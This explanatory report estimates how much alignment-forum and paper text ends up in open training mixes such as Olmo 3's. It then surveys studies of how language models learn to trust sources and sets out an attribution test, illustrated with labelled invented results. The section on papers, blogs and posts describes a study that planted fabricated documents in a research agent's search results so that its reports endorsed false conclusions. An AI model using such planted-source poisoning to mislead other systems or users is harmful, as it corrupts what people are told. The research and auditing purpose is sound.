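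Some builders treat duplicates as a sign of quality. The builders of the open language model described in *K2-V2* (2025) removed the extra copies, then repeated each document according to how many there had been. Web documents with 2 to 5 copies count 3 times, those with up to 100 count 5 times, those with up to 1,000 count 8 times, and those with more count 10 times. The post with 15 copies would count 5 times, while a blog essay with a single copy would count once, even if it was just as good. Papers and other text from outside Common Crawl count twice if they had any duplicates, so this method could favour widely mirrored forum posts over papers.

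### Mixture weights and deliberate repeats

Ai2 chose Olmo 3's mixture weights, the share given to each source, by training many tiny models on different mixes and testing each one. It used the results to predict the best mix, and generally avoided repeating any source more than 4 to 7 times. The tests covered subjects like science, mathematics and code, so papers got their weight because they helped with those subjects, and any effect on the amount of alignment text was accidental.

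Dividing the tokens in Olmo 3's final mix by those in the original pool gives the average number of copies.

| Source | Tokens in the pool | Tokens in the mix | Average copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 8.14 trillion | 4.51 trillion | 0.55 |
| Science PDFs | 972 billion | 805 billion | 0.83 |
| arXiv LaTeX files | 21.4 billion | 50.8 billion | 2.4 |

The figure for web pages already includes the effect of the quality classifier, so an auditor shouldn't multiply it by a survival rate from a different classifier. Ai2 ranked the pages within each topic and repeated the best ones instead of using a single cut-off. In one example from Ettinger and colleagues, the bottom 40% of pages are left out and the top 5% appear 7 times. One LessWrong post could therefore be left out while another appears several times, so the average of 0.55 is a poor guide to any single post. The mix also has much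 more text about science and software than the pool does, which probably increases how often technical alignment posts appear.

A paper from 2022 that was in both the PDFs and the LaTeX files would appear about 3.2 times on average. One from June 2024 would be too late for the LaTeX files, which end in April 2023, so it would appear about 0.8 times unless the training data also included it as a web page. Most safety papers published since 2020 are probably too recent to get the higher arXiv weight.

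Generous assumptions give a ceiling for Olmo 3. If the data had included every LessWrong post up to 2026, 7 times each, the posts would total about 760 million tokens, or 0.013% of the 5.93 trillion in the mix. Four thousand long papers appearing 3.2 times each would total about 210 million tokens, or 0.004%. The first figure is higher mainly because it includes LessWrong's posts on subjects other than alignment.

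Different models can also train on the same mix for different lengths of time. According to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), the OLMo 2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters went through their mix once, while the one with 32 billion went through it about one and a half times. An estimate for one model in a family may therefore be too low for a larger one.

Midtraining doesn't necessarily add many more repeats of any one paper. For Olmo 3, Ai2 took 5 billion tokens from a 240-billion-token pool of high-quality PDFs, so a typical paper in the pool had about a 2% chance of appearing again. High-quality web pages had about the same chance, but Ai2 used nearly all of one crawl that focused on science and technology pages.

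A developer can easily add more alignment text on purpose than the training data would contain by accident. StampyAI's full dataset has roughly 120 million tokens. Added once to a midtraining mix of 100 billion tokens, it would make up 0.12%, more than ten times the highest share for forum posts or papers in the worked example. When a model's midtraining data is unknown, the most important uncertainty is probably whether the developer added text like this.

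### Checking the estimate in an open dataset

If the training set is public, an auditor can measure most of this directly. *What's In My Big Data?* (Elazar, Bhagia et al., 2024) presents tools that count the documents from each web domain and search for phrases in ten large datasets. *Infini-gram* (2024) describes a search engine that counts exact matches for a phrase of any length in Dolma, RedPajama, The Pile and C4, which together have about 5 trillion tokens. The engine can also retrieve documents that contain a given phrase or combination of phrases. Ai2's OLMoTrace uses similar technology to find passages in an OLMo model's training data that match its answers word for word, although a match doesn't prove that the model got its answer from that document.

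Counting by domain is quicker, but it works only if the dataset keeps web addresses. Of the ten datasets that Elazar and colleagues examined, C4, RedPajama and three others had them. The Pile and OpenWebText did not, so a count for lesswrong.com would find nothing there even if the posts were present. Phrase search avoids the problem:

1. Pick 200 posts at random from a full list of the forum's posts, leaving out any that are newer than the dataset.
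2. From each post, copy two distinctive sentences, one from the middle and one from near the end. Avoid formulas, links and lines that other people like to quote.
3. Search for documents that contain both sentences. This excludes nearly all quotations, since few people quote two distant parts of the same post.
4. Open each match to make sure that it really is the post. If there are no matches, try each sentence alone, because the extraction software may have changed a quotation mark or cut off the ending.
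5. Divide the number of matching documents by 200.

The result combines the share captured, the share surviving and the number of copies, so it replaces three of the four numbers in the estimate. Suppose 40 of the 200 posts turn up, 10 of them twice. That is 50 documents, or 0.25 per post. Multiplying 0.25 by the 109 million tokens in LessWrong's posts gives about 27 million tokens.

If the true share is 20%, a sample of 200 posts could show anywhere from about 14% to 26% by chance. Long posts contain far more of the text than short ones, so dividing the words in the matching documents by the words in all 200 posts gives a more accurate estimate. The auditor can then do the same with papers, using sentences from the main text rather than the abstract, which appears in many more places.

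This works best on the final training mix. If only the original pool is public, the auditor still has to apply the mixture weights. Ai2 released reconstructions of the Olmo 3 mixes that include all the tokens the models trained on, so deliberate repeats should show up there.

### Common mistakes

Announcement posts are easy to mistake for papers. *A descriptive, not prescriptive, overview of current AI Alignment Research* is an Alignment Forum post about Kirchner and colleagues' study that contains a shortened version of the whole paper. A sentence in the abstract about the field's rapid growth appears word for word in both. A search for that sentence would find the paper, the post and the post's copy on GreaterWrong, and someone counting quickly might record three papers. One extracted copy of the post contains most of the text twice, so a tool that counts occurrences rather than documents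 would add another.

Searching for the title can fail too. *Understanding AI alignment research* has also gone by the name *Researching Alignment Research*, and the reference list of *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) uses that name. The citation StampyAI recommends gives an incorrect arXiv number. A sentence from the body of the paper is a more reliable search term than the title or the arXiv number.

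The number of documents in a dataset can differ from the number of works. Olmo 3's arXiv pool has 3.95 million documents and ends in April 2023, but all of arXiv has fewer than 3 million papers even now, so some papers must be split into several documents or included more than once. Some documents are also empty. Elazar and colleagues found 3,877 of these in RedPajama, all in its arXiv section, where a document count would treat them as papers.

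Percentages can also mislead. Elazar and colleagues report that arxiv.org accounts for more than 12% of RedPajama's 930 million documents. That would be over 110 million papers, far more than arXiv holds. The discrepancy is probably because the accompanying chart is based on tokens and the count covers only documents with a web address. Before comparing a forum's share with arXiv's, an auditor should check that both shares use the same unit and cover the same set of documents.

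### Models with secret training data

These checks work for a model like GPT-6 or Claude only if the developer publishes its training data. Otherwise, outsiders can measure only one of the four numbers, the amount of text that authors have put online. A company's own crawler may have captured more of LessWrong than Common Crawl did, and its filters may keep more or less forum prose. Nobody outside the company can tell how often it repeated either source in training, or whether it added a collection of alignment text by hand.

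Researchers use membership inference tests to try to determine from a model's behaviour whether a particular document was in its training data. Even a reliable positive result would show only that the text was in the data, not whether it came from the original post, a mirror or a long quotation. It also would not show how much text from forums or papers the data contained in total.

It is reasonable to assume that closed models were trained on both well-known forum posts and well-known papers, because both are easy to obtain and exist in many copies. Open datasets suggest that each kind makes up a tiny share of pretraining text unless someone adds it deliberately, but they don't show whether a closed model was trained on more of one than the other.

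## How training can teach a model which sources to trust

Pretraining data normally has no labels marking documents as reliable or unreliable, but a model can still learn to treat some sources differently from others. At each token, the training software calculates a loss, which is larger the less probability the model gave to the token that actually comes next. It then adjusts the model to reduce that loss. If a cue about a document's source helps predict the claims that follow, a model that uses the cue will have a lower loss, so training favours using it.

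Suppose that half the documents in a corpus come from site A and half from site B, and that each answers a yes-or-no question. Site A's answers agree with the rest of the corpus 90% of the time and site B's only 50%. A model that ignores the site can expect agreement only 70% of the time, and its average loss is 0.88 bits per answer. Using the site lowers that loss to 0.73 bits. These figures are the same even if the answer most of the corpus gives is false.

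The text itself can also reveal how reliable it is. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, trained small models on artificial examples that each stated two facts. In a share *ρ* of the examples both facts were correct, and in the others both were random. Once a model has memorised the correct facts, it can use the first fact in an example to judge how much to expect a correct second one. With very many possible wrong answers, this saves the following number of bits on the second fact:

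*H*(*ρ*) = −*ρ* log₂ *ρ* − (1 − *ρ*) log₂ (1 − *ρ*)

Learning whether an example is correct provides an average of 1 bit of information if half the examples are correct, 0.72 bits if 80% are, and 0.08 bits if 99% are. A model can therefore gain much more from tracking reliability in a mixed corpus than in one that is nearly all correct. False statements do cluster somewhat in real text. In a set of annotated news articles, two statements from the same article were both false about twice as often as expected by chance.

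This explains why a model would learn to predict different sources differently, but not why it would repeat one source's claims when a question mentions no source. A model could learn to favor a source because it agrees with other text, because it is repeated often, because of what other documents say about it, or because of later training on human or model preferences.

### Agreement with other text

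Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested the first route by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller dataset. They used facts about 4,000 famous people and replaced most of the names with meaningless aliases. Short definitions, such as "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", told the model whom an alias stood for. Here "xyz" is the alias and "qwerty" is a tag that plays the part of a source. The training had two stages:

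1. The model trained on definitions together with questions and answers about the aliases. Definitions with one tag always fitted the answers, and definitions with another tag never did.
2. The model trained on definitions of new aliases, some with each tag. This stage had no questions, so favouring either tag did nothing to reduce the loss.

The researchers then asked the 2.8-billion-parameter model about the new aliases. It answered better when the definition had the reliable tag. The difference was small but clear across 20 runs, and it must have come from the first stage because both tags were random strings.

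When each tag was right only half the time, the model did not distinguish between them. When the tags were 95% accurate, the model absorbed wrong definitions with the reliable tag better than correct ones with the unreliable tag. A model could therefore accept occasional errors from a source with a good record. The effect first became noticeable in models with 1 billion parameters and was stronger in larger ones.

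Krasheninnikov and colleagues could not recover an alias's tag from the model's internal state, which suggests that the model learned more from the reliable definitions during training and does not look up the source when it answers. A model may therefore repeat a claim because of its source without retaining any record of that source.

In a test that asked directly for the person's name, the model did even better on definitions with a tag it had never seen than on those with the reliable tag. It may have learned to discount the unreliable source more than to favour the reliable one. These results all come from toy datasets, and nobody has a full explanation of the effect.

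In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) used text that looks more like ordinary writing. They invented 1,000 people, wrote conflicting biographies of each in two styles, and fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on both. They then measured which version of each fact the model assigned a higher probability. It favored facts from newspaper-style text over those from social media posts 61% of the time, and facts from scientific reports over those from social media posts 59% of the time, where 50% would mean no preference. It favored newspapers and scientific reports equally. It favored facts from correctly spelled text over those from poorly spelled text 60% of the time.

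To find out where such preferences come from, the researchers started some biographies with "According to" and the name of an invented newspaper. For some of the people, extra biographies backed one group of newspapers over another by up to nine to one. The model then favoured the better-supported newspapers even for people about whom there was no extra evidence. When the groups had equal support, it had almost no preference. The same method could reverse an existing preference. After training in which most of the evidence backed novels, the model favoured facts written in the style of a novel over those in newspaper style.

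These experiments also used only fine-tuning and artificial biographies. LessWrong posts aren't much like tweets or scientific reports, so the 59% figure doesn't show how often a model would favor an alignment post over a paper. The experiments still make it plausible that a model's preference for a style depends on how often text in that style agrees with other text.

A model could also trust a new source more because its style resembles that of older, reliable ones. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, propose that models group truthful writers into a "persona" based on features such as formality. When they trained small models on artificial arithmetic data, the models could extend a writer's truthfulness to new kinds of problems only if the data included a group of writers who were truthful across all kinds of problems. If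 they are right, a model could give an unknown author's first alignment paper some credit just because it resembles other papers.

Agreement among sources is a poor test of truth when their errors are also consistent with one another. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained models from scratch on mathematics problems that each appeared with one correct and one incorrect solution. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 59% of the total probability it assigned to that solution and all possible wrong ones. It would have given 50% if it had only reproduced the frequencies in the data. When a single false rule produced all the errors, the share was 49%, so the model did not prefer the correct solution. Results were similar for models with up to 3 billion parameters, except with one false rule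 of a different kind.

Training could teach a model to trust a group of alignment writers who share a mistaken assumption as much as a group who are right. The mistaken group could be a forum community or an academic field.

### Names and URLs at the start of documents

Some researchers have labeled documents with their source during pretraining. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models from scratch on artificial biographies. One eighth of the tokens came from useful biographies, whose facts each appeared 100 times. The rest came from biographies of 100 million other people, who appeared so rarely that the models could learn almost nothing about them.

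In an experiment by Allen-Zhu and Li, filler in the training data reduced a model's capacity for useful facts by a factor of 20. When every useful biography began with the same special token, the reduction was a factor of 2. Allen-Zhu and Li compare the token to putting "wikipedia.org" before every Wikipedia paragraph, and they point out that nobody had to tell the model which label marked the useful text.

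The filler biographies weren't repeated enough to learn, but they weren't false and didn't contradict the useful ones. The experiment shows that a label can help a model learn from a source whose facts recur often. A forum whose members often restate one another's ideas would fit that description, whether or not the ideas are right.

In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) trained language models on web pages from the DCLM dataset. For the first 90% of training, they put each page's domain name, such as en.wikipedia.org, before its text. They left it out for the last 10% so that the models would also work without it. A model with 1.6 billion parameters, trained this way on 160 billion tokens, did as well on average across ten tests as one trained without domain names on 240 billion tokens. The method improved models of every size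 tested, from 600 million to 8 billion parameters, although each result comes from a single training run.

Random strings worked as well as the real domain names, as long as every document from a site had the same string. The benefit therefore came from marking which documents shared a site rather than from the names' meaning. Gao and colleagues could not tell whether the model had learned to prioritise better sites or had only organised the text better.

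Domain names could also steer the finished model. It scored 61% on a test of common-sense questions when each question followed the address of a trivia site, and 54% when each followed the address of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts. Adding made-up addresses suited to each test hardly changed an ordinary model's average score across the ten tests. These tests didn't measure whether a model accepts one site's claim over another's.

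Later work narrows what these results can show about sources:

- *Other labels can work as well.* *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) reports that URLs sped up pretraining, while quality scores and topic labels made no noticeable difference. Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond URLs*, then found that more finely graded quality scores gave about the same speed-up as URLs. With either one, a model with 1.5 billion parameters needed only 60 billion tokens to match an ordinary model trained on 100 billion. The benefit may therefore have more to do with detailed labels in general than with knowing the source.
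- *Labels can make it harder to do without them.* Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, trained models on artificial languages with 32 possible grammars. Given the first five tokens of a sentence, a model trained without labels completed it grammatically 81% of the time. A model that had often trained with full labels never did. With 25 tokens to go on, the two did about equally well.

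The second result suggests that an ordinary model, trained without URLs, may be better at recognising a source from a short passage than a model trained with them, because it never had a label to rely on. This is a guess, since the result comes from artificial grammars and may not hold for web text.

### Repetition

A model can also favor a claim because it appears more often. In Krestnikov's experiments, when solutions based on one false rule outnumbered correct ones by three to two, the model preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs. At four to one, it did so in 90%. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) reports a similar effect within prompts, where repeating a claim from a less credible source can make a model choose it over one from a more credible source.

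It can be reasonable to give weight to numbers. Suppose that a claim is equally likely to be true or false at the outset, and that a source is right about such claims with probability *p*. If the source asserts the claim, the log-odds in its favour are:

ln (*p* ÷ (1 − *p*))

Log-odds from independent sources add together. In the table, one kind of source is right 60% of the time and the other 80%. These figures are illustrative and are not estimates for forums or journals.

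| Evidence for the claim | Log-odds | Probability that it is true |
|---|---|---|
| One 60% source | 0.41 | 60% |
| Three independent 60% sources | 1.22 | 77% |
| One 80% source | 1.39 | 80% |
| Four independent 60% sources | 1.62 | 84% |
| One 60% source and nine copies | 0.41 | 60% |
| The same ten texts, counted as independent | 4.05 | 98% |

If three of the weaker sources assert a claim and the stronger one denies it, the claim has a 46% chance of being true. If a fourth weaker source independently asserts it, the chance rises to 56%.

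A copied post adds no evidence, because it repeats the original's claim whether or not that claim is right. Many alignment posts fall somewhere between a copy and an independent judgement, because their authors have read the same essays. Suppose two posts make the same claim. The first author is right 60% of the time, and the second has a 50% chance of repeating the first and otherwise judges independently with the same accuracy. Together, the posts raise the natural log-odds that the claim is true by 0.54. The second post adds only 0.13 of that, about a third of what an independent post would add. Likewise, twenty papers that cite one experiment provide less evidence than twenty independent experiments.

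Next-word prediction has no built-in way to correct for documents that repeat the same source. The loss does not depend on whether two documents have the same origin, so each copy that survives deduplication counts as another training example. For pure prediction, counting every copy is right, because a model that assigns a higher probability to a frequently repeated sentence will have a lower loss, even if every version goes back to one author.

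Deduplication usually keeps a second post that makes the same argument in new words. Such paraphrases may well have more effect than exact copies, because varied wording helps models learn a fact. Li, Cao and colleagues therefore described each invented person's details in five different ways.

The table shows how an ideal reasoner would combine evidence, but models can be far from ideal. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), two models moved towards a suggested answer even when the prompt stated that the answer's source was right 0% of the time.

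### What other texts say about a source

A model also trains on many remarks about sources. A paper may cite an earlier result as established, and a blogger may dismiss a paper as badly designed. These remarks help the model predict the text that follows, because writers usually build on work they praise and argue against work they dismiss. A model could learn a site's reputation this way without training on any of its pages.

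In alignment, a source's reputation could help either forum posts or papers, because forum posts discuss papers in detail and some papers credit forum essays, as the paper by Tice and colleagues does. But reputation can reflect fame more than accuracy. The finished models in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) responded slightly more to a source's popularity than to its reliability, although both effects were weak.

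A paper that quotes a forum claim in order to reject it could still strengthen the claim in the model. In a side experiment, Krasheninnikov and colleagues replaced the random tags with "is" and "isn't", so that the definitions affirmed or denied who an alias was. Questions about the person's identity showed that the model had absorbed the affirmed definitions better than the denied ones, but questions about details such as the person's country showed no such difference. These short, artificial denials are very different from a full rebuttal, though.

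### Later training on preferences

After pretraining, developers usually have people or other models compare pairs of a model's answers, then train the model to give answers more like the preferred ones. If the judges tend to prefer answers that cite journals, the model may learn to cite journals, regardless of what it learned in pretraining. If they reward confident, readable explanations instead, the model could become less likely to cite journals.

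Fine-tuning on a few examples can change how truthfully a model answers unrelated questions. Joshi and colleagues fine-tuned Alpaca, a model that already followed instructions, on truthful answers to questions that people often get wrong. Its share of truthful answers to unrelated questions rose from 32% to 58%, according to human graders. Fine-tuning on false answers reduced the share to 7%. About 160 examples worked as well as four times as many. On a second set of common misconceptions, fine-tuning on truthful answers made little difference, but fine-tuning on false answers still clearly made the model less truthful.

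They trained directly on correct answers rather than on preferences, and they didn't vary the sources. Still, the result makes it plausible that judges who reward journal citations in medical answers could change how a model treats sources on alignment, even if no judge rated an answer about alignment. But such training might change only which sources the model mentions, without changing what it learned from the others.

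### Which source cues are left

Most of the experiments with labels gave the model access to them. But ordinary training text usually comes without its URL, so the model has to infer the source from the remaining text.

| Cue | Suggests | Does it reach the model? |
|---|---|---|
| The page's URL | The exact site | Usually not |
| Site name, menus and vote score | A forum | Text extraction often removes them |
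| arXiv stamp or conference name | A paper | Depends on the file format and software |
| Reference list | A paper | Some collections remove it |
| Citations in the text | A paper or a formal post | Often, sometimes only as labels |
| "Epistemic status" line | A forum post or blog | Often, but some surface rules delete it |
| Style and vocabulary | Either | Almost always |

Fan and colleagues trained a small classifier to identify which of 13 Guardian writers had written an article, using a language model's internal state after at most the first 100 tokens. At the model's later layers, the classifier identified the right author every time. Journalists often have regular subjects, so it probably relied on topic as well as style. The result shows that the model's internal state contains information about who wrote a text, but not that the model uses this information to weigh claims.

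Many LessWrong authors begin a post with the phrase "Epistemic status", followed by a note on how sure they are or how much work went into the post. The phrase can identify the community almost as well as the site's name. The note usually expresses doubt, so if a model gives less weight to such posts, it could be because of the stated uncertainty and not the forum. C4's punctuation rule would delete a line like "Epistemic status: speculative" because it has no full stop, and the speculation would then look more confident than the author intended.

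These models process text in order, so a cue can affect predictions only for the words after it. When Li, Cao and colleagues put the newspaper's name at the start of each biography, the model learned to represent newspapers with similar records in similar ways, but it didn't when the name came at the end. A reference list therefore can't help the model weigh the claims before it, but citations in the text can. If the training software splits a paper into pieces, style is the one cue that should still be present in every piece.

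A model may also fail to connect a site's name with the site's text. Suppose a model has trained on thousands of remarks about LessWrong and thousands of LessWrong posts that never mention the site. The remarks could affect how it responds to "according to a LessWrong post" in a prompt without having affected what it learned from the posts.

### Hypotheses for alignment text

None of these experiments used alignment text, so any conclusion about forum posts and papers is an inference. At least four hypotheses are plausible.

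Across the web, formal writing agrees with other text more often than informal writing does. If this holds for alignment papers, a model should learn a claim better from a paper than from a forum post that says the same thing. Careful, formal posts on the Alignment Forum should get much of the same benefit.

When few papers discuss a theoretical question, forum posts may be most of the text that a new claim can agree or disagree with. Agreement and repetition would then both push the model towards the forums' view, even if it generally favours formal writing. In experiments by Li, Cao and colleagues, a nine-to-one majority was enough to reverse a style preference, although those experiments used invented people and fine-tuning.

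A model may rate "a peer-reviewed paper" above "a LessWrong post" when a prompt names them, because of what people write about journals and forums. But its answers could still rely mainly on forum arguments when a question names no source.

Alignment text is such a small part of most pretraining mixes that a model may learn nothing specific to alignment sources and instead apply what it has learned from forums and papers in general. It would then treat LessWrong roughly like any other discussion site or essay blog, and the site's record of being right or wrong about AI would hardly affect how much the model trusts it.

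The second and third hypotheses fit together well and seem the most likely for theoretical topics, because they don't require the model to identify each post's source during training. The first is more plausible for experimental results, which papers cover much more thoroughly. If a developer has trained the model to prefer certain sources, that training could outweigh all four in the answers users get.

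## Testing which sources a model defers to

Researchers measure a model's source preference by changing only the source a claim is attributed to and checking whether the model's answers change. There seems to be no published test that compares LessWrong with a journal in this way, or that uses alignment text of any kind. Three studies from 2026 tested other sources, and an auditor could adapt their methods.

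### Preferences between kinds of source

*Whose Facts Win?* used made-up facts, so the models couldn't already know the answers. Each prompt had two tables about the same fictional person, place or product, and the tables disagreed on one detail, such as a date of birth. The model had to choose one of the two versions. The researchers first showed the tables without sources, then attributed each to an invented government office, newspaper, private individual or social media user. They measured how much this changed the probability of an answer:

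source preference = *P*(answer | sources named) − *P*(answer | no sources)

The researchers tested 13 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters on 7,440 pairs of tables. Eleven of the models preferred both kinds of institution, governments and newspapers, to both kinds of individual. The models' rankings of the four source types largely agreed, with an average Kendall's *W* of 0.74, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no agreement. Governments ranked first overall, followed by newspapers and then individuals.

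When the prompt included a social media user's table twice, under the same username, the models switched from the government's version to the user's, an average shift of 30 percentage points. Naming two users above a single table shifted them by only 6 points, so repeating the text mattered more than the number of users named. An auditor who gives a model three mirrored copies of a LessWrong post and one journal article would therefore test repetition as well as source.

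*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models from six providers using the names of real news outlets, online shops and research venues. The research set has 50 journals and conferences, ten each from computational linguistics, computer vision, medicine, physics and mathematics, and social science. It doesn't include arXiv, any blog or forum, or a general machine-learning conference such as ICML.

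For the research venues, they had ChatGPT write two paraphrases of a real paper's title and abstract. They attributed each paraphrase to a different venue and asked the model which paper belonged on a seminar reading list. The New England Journal of Medicine won 96% of its comparisons when the papers were about medicine, but 19% when they were about computer vision. A test with alignment claims should therefore use a journal that could plausibly publish them. Choosing papers for a reading list also involves judging whether they suit the seminar, so these choices don't show which paper's claims a model would accept.

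Khan and colleagues also tried to remove the preferences by telling models not to favour any source. The instruction had little effect and sometimes strengthened the preferences. They tried it only with news articles, so it is unclear whether it would work for journals.

### Accepting a wrong answer

A model may favour one source over another and still reject an obvious error from either. In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) tested whether models would abandon correct answers when a source contradicted them. They asked eight models trivia questions, then repeated each question with a note that began "According to the verified source" and gave a wrong answer. One model correctly said that Ophelia is a moon of Uranus, but changed its answer to Saturn after such a note.

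In seven of the eight models, the note flipped between 45% (GPT-5.4) and 88% (Grok-4.20) of the initially correct answers. In Gemini-3.1-Pro it flipped 0.6%, although the scoring software could not interpret almost a quarter of that model's answers. In the five open-weight models, a hedged note ("One source suggests…") flipped the fewest answers and the verified source flipped the most. The effect therefore depends on how authoritative the note sounds, not just on the presence of a wrong answer in the prompt.

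Language models also tend to agree with their users, so Kumar and Chopra tested whether deferring to a source was the same behaviour. They had the user claim to be an expert and suggest the same wrong answers. With GPT-5.4, the source's note raised the share of wrong answers by 34.5 points, while the user's claim lowered it by 3.1.

They then compared each open-weight model's internal activity with and without the source's note, and subtracted the difference while the model was answering. In Qwen3.5, this reduced agreement with the wrong source by 70 points and agreement with the wrong user by 17. Subtracting the equivalent pattern for the user reduced agreement with the source by 11 points and with the user by 42. GPT-OSS gave a similar result. The method separated the two behaviours less cleanly in OLMo-3.1 and failed to separate them in OLMo-2, and it could not control either one in Gemma-4.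 Training against flattery could therefore leave deference to sources largely intact in at least some models.

### Papers, blogs and posts

These studies do not show whether a model would favor a journal over LessWrong. The ranking in *Whose Facts Win?* suggests it might, because a LessWrong author is an individual writing online. But LessWrong has a reputation, good or bad, that an invented username lacks. Khan and colleagues compared journals only with other research venues. The phrase "verified source" implies that someone has checked the claim, which many readers would not assume of a journal article.

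Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) came closest to a direct test in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*. They studied research agents, which search for sources and write a long report. For each of 100 research tasks, they invented a false conclusion and had a language model present it as a scientific paper, a blog article, a news story and an online post. They then added one of these documents to the agent's search results and checked whether the final report endorsed the conclusion.

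| Document | Reports that endorsed the false conclusion |
|---|---|
| Paper | 61.0% |
| Blog article | 53.0% |
| News story | 44.0% |
| Online post | 37.5% |

No report endorsed the false conclusion without a planted document. The paper outperformed the blog article by 8 points and the post by 23.5 points. A LessWrong essay probably falls between the blog article and the post. In a separate comparison, papers from highly regarded institutions succeeded 61.0% of the time and papers from obscure ones 46.2%, so format may matter at least as much as the institution's name.

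But the four formats differ in more than their label. A paper normally has a methods section and numbers given to several decimal places, and a post may not. These results therefore can't separate the effect of the model recognising a paper from the effect of the apparent evidence in it.

Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, showed six models a workplace chat in which four sources gave different estimates of a number, and varied how one source presented its estimate. A bare claim had almost no influence when the other three sources disagreed with it. Adding a plausible description of the method moved the models most of the way towards the estimate, and adding statistics moved them further.

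Impossible statistics, such as a margin of error far too small for the sample, added about 74% as much influence as valid ones. All six models could identify that error nearly every time when asked to review the claim on its own. Technical jargon from the wrong field had almost no effect, so scientific-sounding language was not always enough to influence the models.

*How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026) found that style had much less influence. Eleven models had to decide whether a table or figure from a paper supported a claim, and rewording the claim hardly affected their accuracy. Style probably mattered less here because the models were given the evidence. Many alignment claims are about future systems or experiments that the reader can't check, so style could matter more for them, but neither study tested this.

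### A matched attribution test

An auditor can test alignment sources directly with the following procedure:

1. Collect about 200 findings from alignment research that came out after the model's training data ends. Take some from forum posts and some from papers.
2. Write each finding as one plain sentence, then write a false version that reverses it. In an invented example, the true version is "Models trained with a strict grader hid fewer errors than models trained with a lenient one", and the false version says "more errors".
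3. Put one version in the prompt as a note. Attribute it to a LessWrong post, an arXiv preprint, a journal article or no source, and keep the rest of the prompt the same.
4. Ask which version is correct, with both as answer options. Then swap the order of the options and ask again.
5. Record the probability that the model gives to the version in the note. If the developer doesn't make probabilities available, ask the question 20 times and count the answers.

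With four attributions, two versions and two orders, each finding needs 16 prompts. The effect of a source *s* is:

*E*(*s*) = average of [*P*(version in the note | *s*) − *P*(version in the note | no source)]

The average covers all findings, both versions and both orders. The preference for journals over LessWrong is *E*(journal) − *E*(LessWrong). The table shows invented results for an imaginary model.

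| Source (invented data) | Accepts true version | Accepts false version | Average | *E*(*s*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No source | 62% | 48% | 55% | – |
| LessWrong post | 66% | 50% | 58% | +3 |
| arXiv preprint | 72% | 58% | 65% | +10 |
| Journal article | 75% | 63% | 69% | +14 |

This model prefers journals to LessWrong by 11 points. The columns for true and false versions show that this preference does not make it better at telling true findings from false ones, since the journal label raises acceptance of true findings by 13 points and of false ones by 15.

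The sample size is the number of findings, not prompts, because the 16 prompts about each finding are closely related. If the difference between journals and LessWrong has a standard deviation of 30 points across findings, 200 findings give a margin of error of about 4 points. With 50 findings, the margin would be about 8 points, and an 11-point preference would be barely distinguishable from chance.

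Some models may accept nearly everything in a note. If a model accepts 98% of notes citing LessWrong and 99% of those citing journals, both rates are too close to 100% for the test to detect a preference. The auditor should then put both versions in one prompt, with a journal article supporting one and a LessWrong post supporting the other, and run all four combinations of source and order. A model that ignores the labels will choose the journal's version half the time on average, even if it already knows the answer or tends to choose the first option, so a rate above 50% means the model prefers the journal.

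An auditor can also compare a label's effect with the effect of a source's track record. In experiments reported in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), models followed a false claim more often when the prompt gave its source a better record on earlier questions. The auditor can add notes from sources described as right 60%, 80% and 95% of the time. A finding that the journal label has the same effect as an 80% record would be easier to interpret than a figure of 14 points.

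So far, every note is in the same plain style. To measure the effect of style, the auditor should write each finding once like a forum post and once like a paper, and test each version once under each label. Both versions need the same facts, numbers and description of the method. Otherwise the paper-style version would contain more evidence, and a careful reader might reasonably believe it more.

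| Average acceptance (invented data) | Forum style | Paper style |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as a LessWrong post | 58% | 66% |
| Labelled as a journal article | 67% | 77% |

Changing the label adds 9 points in forum style and 11 in paper style, an average of 10. Changing the style adds 8 or 10 points, depending on the label, an average of 9. Someone who compared only ordinary LessWrong posts and journal articles would find a 19-point gap and could easily attribute all of it to the source.

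### How the results can mislead

Many models favour an answer because of its position. Swapping the order cancels this out on average, but a strong position bias can still hide a source preference. If a model chooses option A almost every time, the source label can rarely change its answer. In *Whose Facts Win?*, models with a stronger position bias tended to show weaker source preferences. A measured preference near zero from such a model is therefore weak evidence that it treats sources equally.

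Famous claims cause a different problem, because the model may already know who proposed them. For example, it has probably trained on many discussions of the idea that an AI with almost any goal would try to gain resources, so a note that attributes this idea to a new journal article could look wrong. Using recent findings reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it, because a new paper may report something that its authors posted on a forum a year earlier. The auditor should first ask each question without a note and drop any finding for which the model gives either version a probability above, say, 90%. If the training data is public, a phrase search can also show whether it contains the finding.

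The effect of a source's authority also depends on the type of claim. In *Confident but Conflicted* (2026), a more authoritative source moved four models further towards clearly false claims but made them more resistant to claims phrased in absolute terms. Alignment essays often contain such absolute claims, for instance that no training method can make a system safe. It makes sense to analyse these separately from experimental findings, since the two effects could cancel out in an average.

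How a source is named can also affect the result. Khan and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 Nano chose the Associated Press's fact-checking service 80% of the time when given its name but 53% when given its X handle. Adding an invented forum and an invented journal to the test would show whether LessWrong's name has an effect of its own. If "a LessWrong post" and a post on the invented forum have the same effect, the model is probably responding to the word "post".

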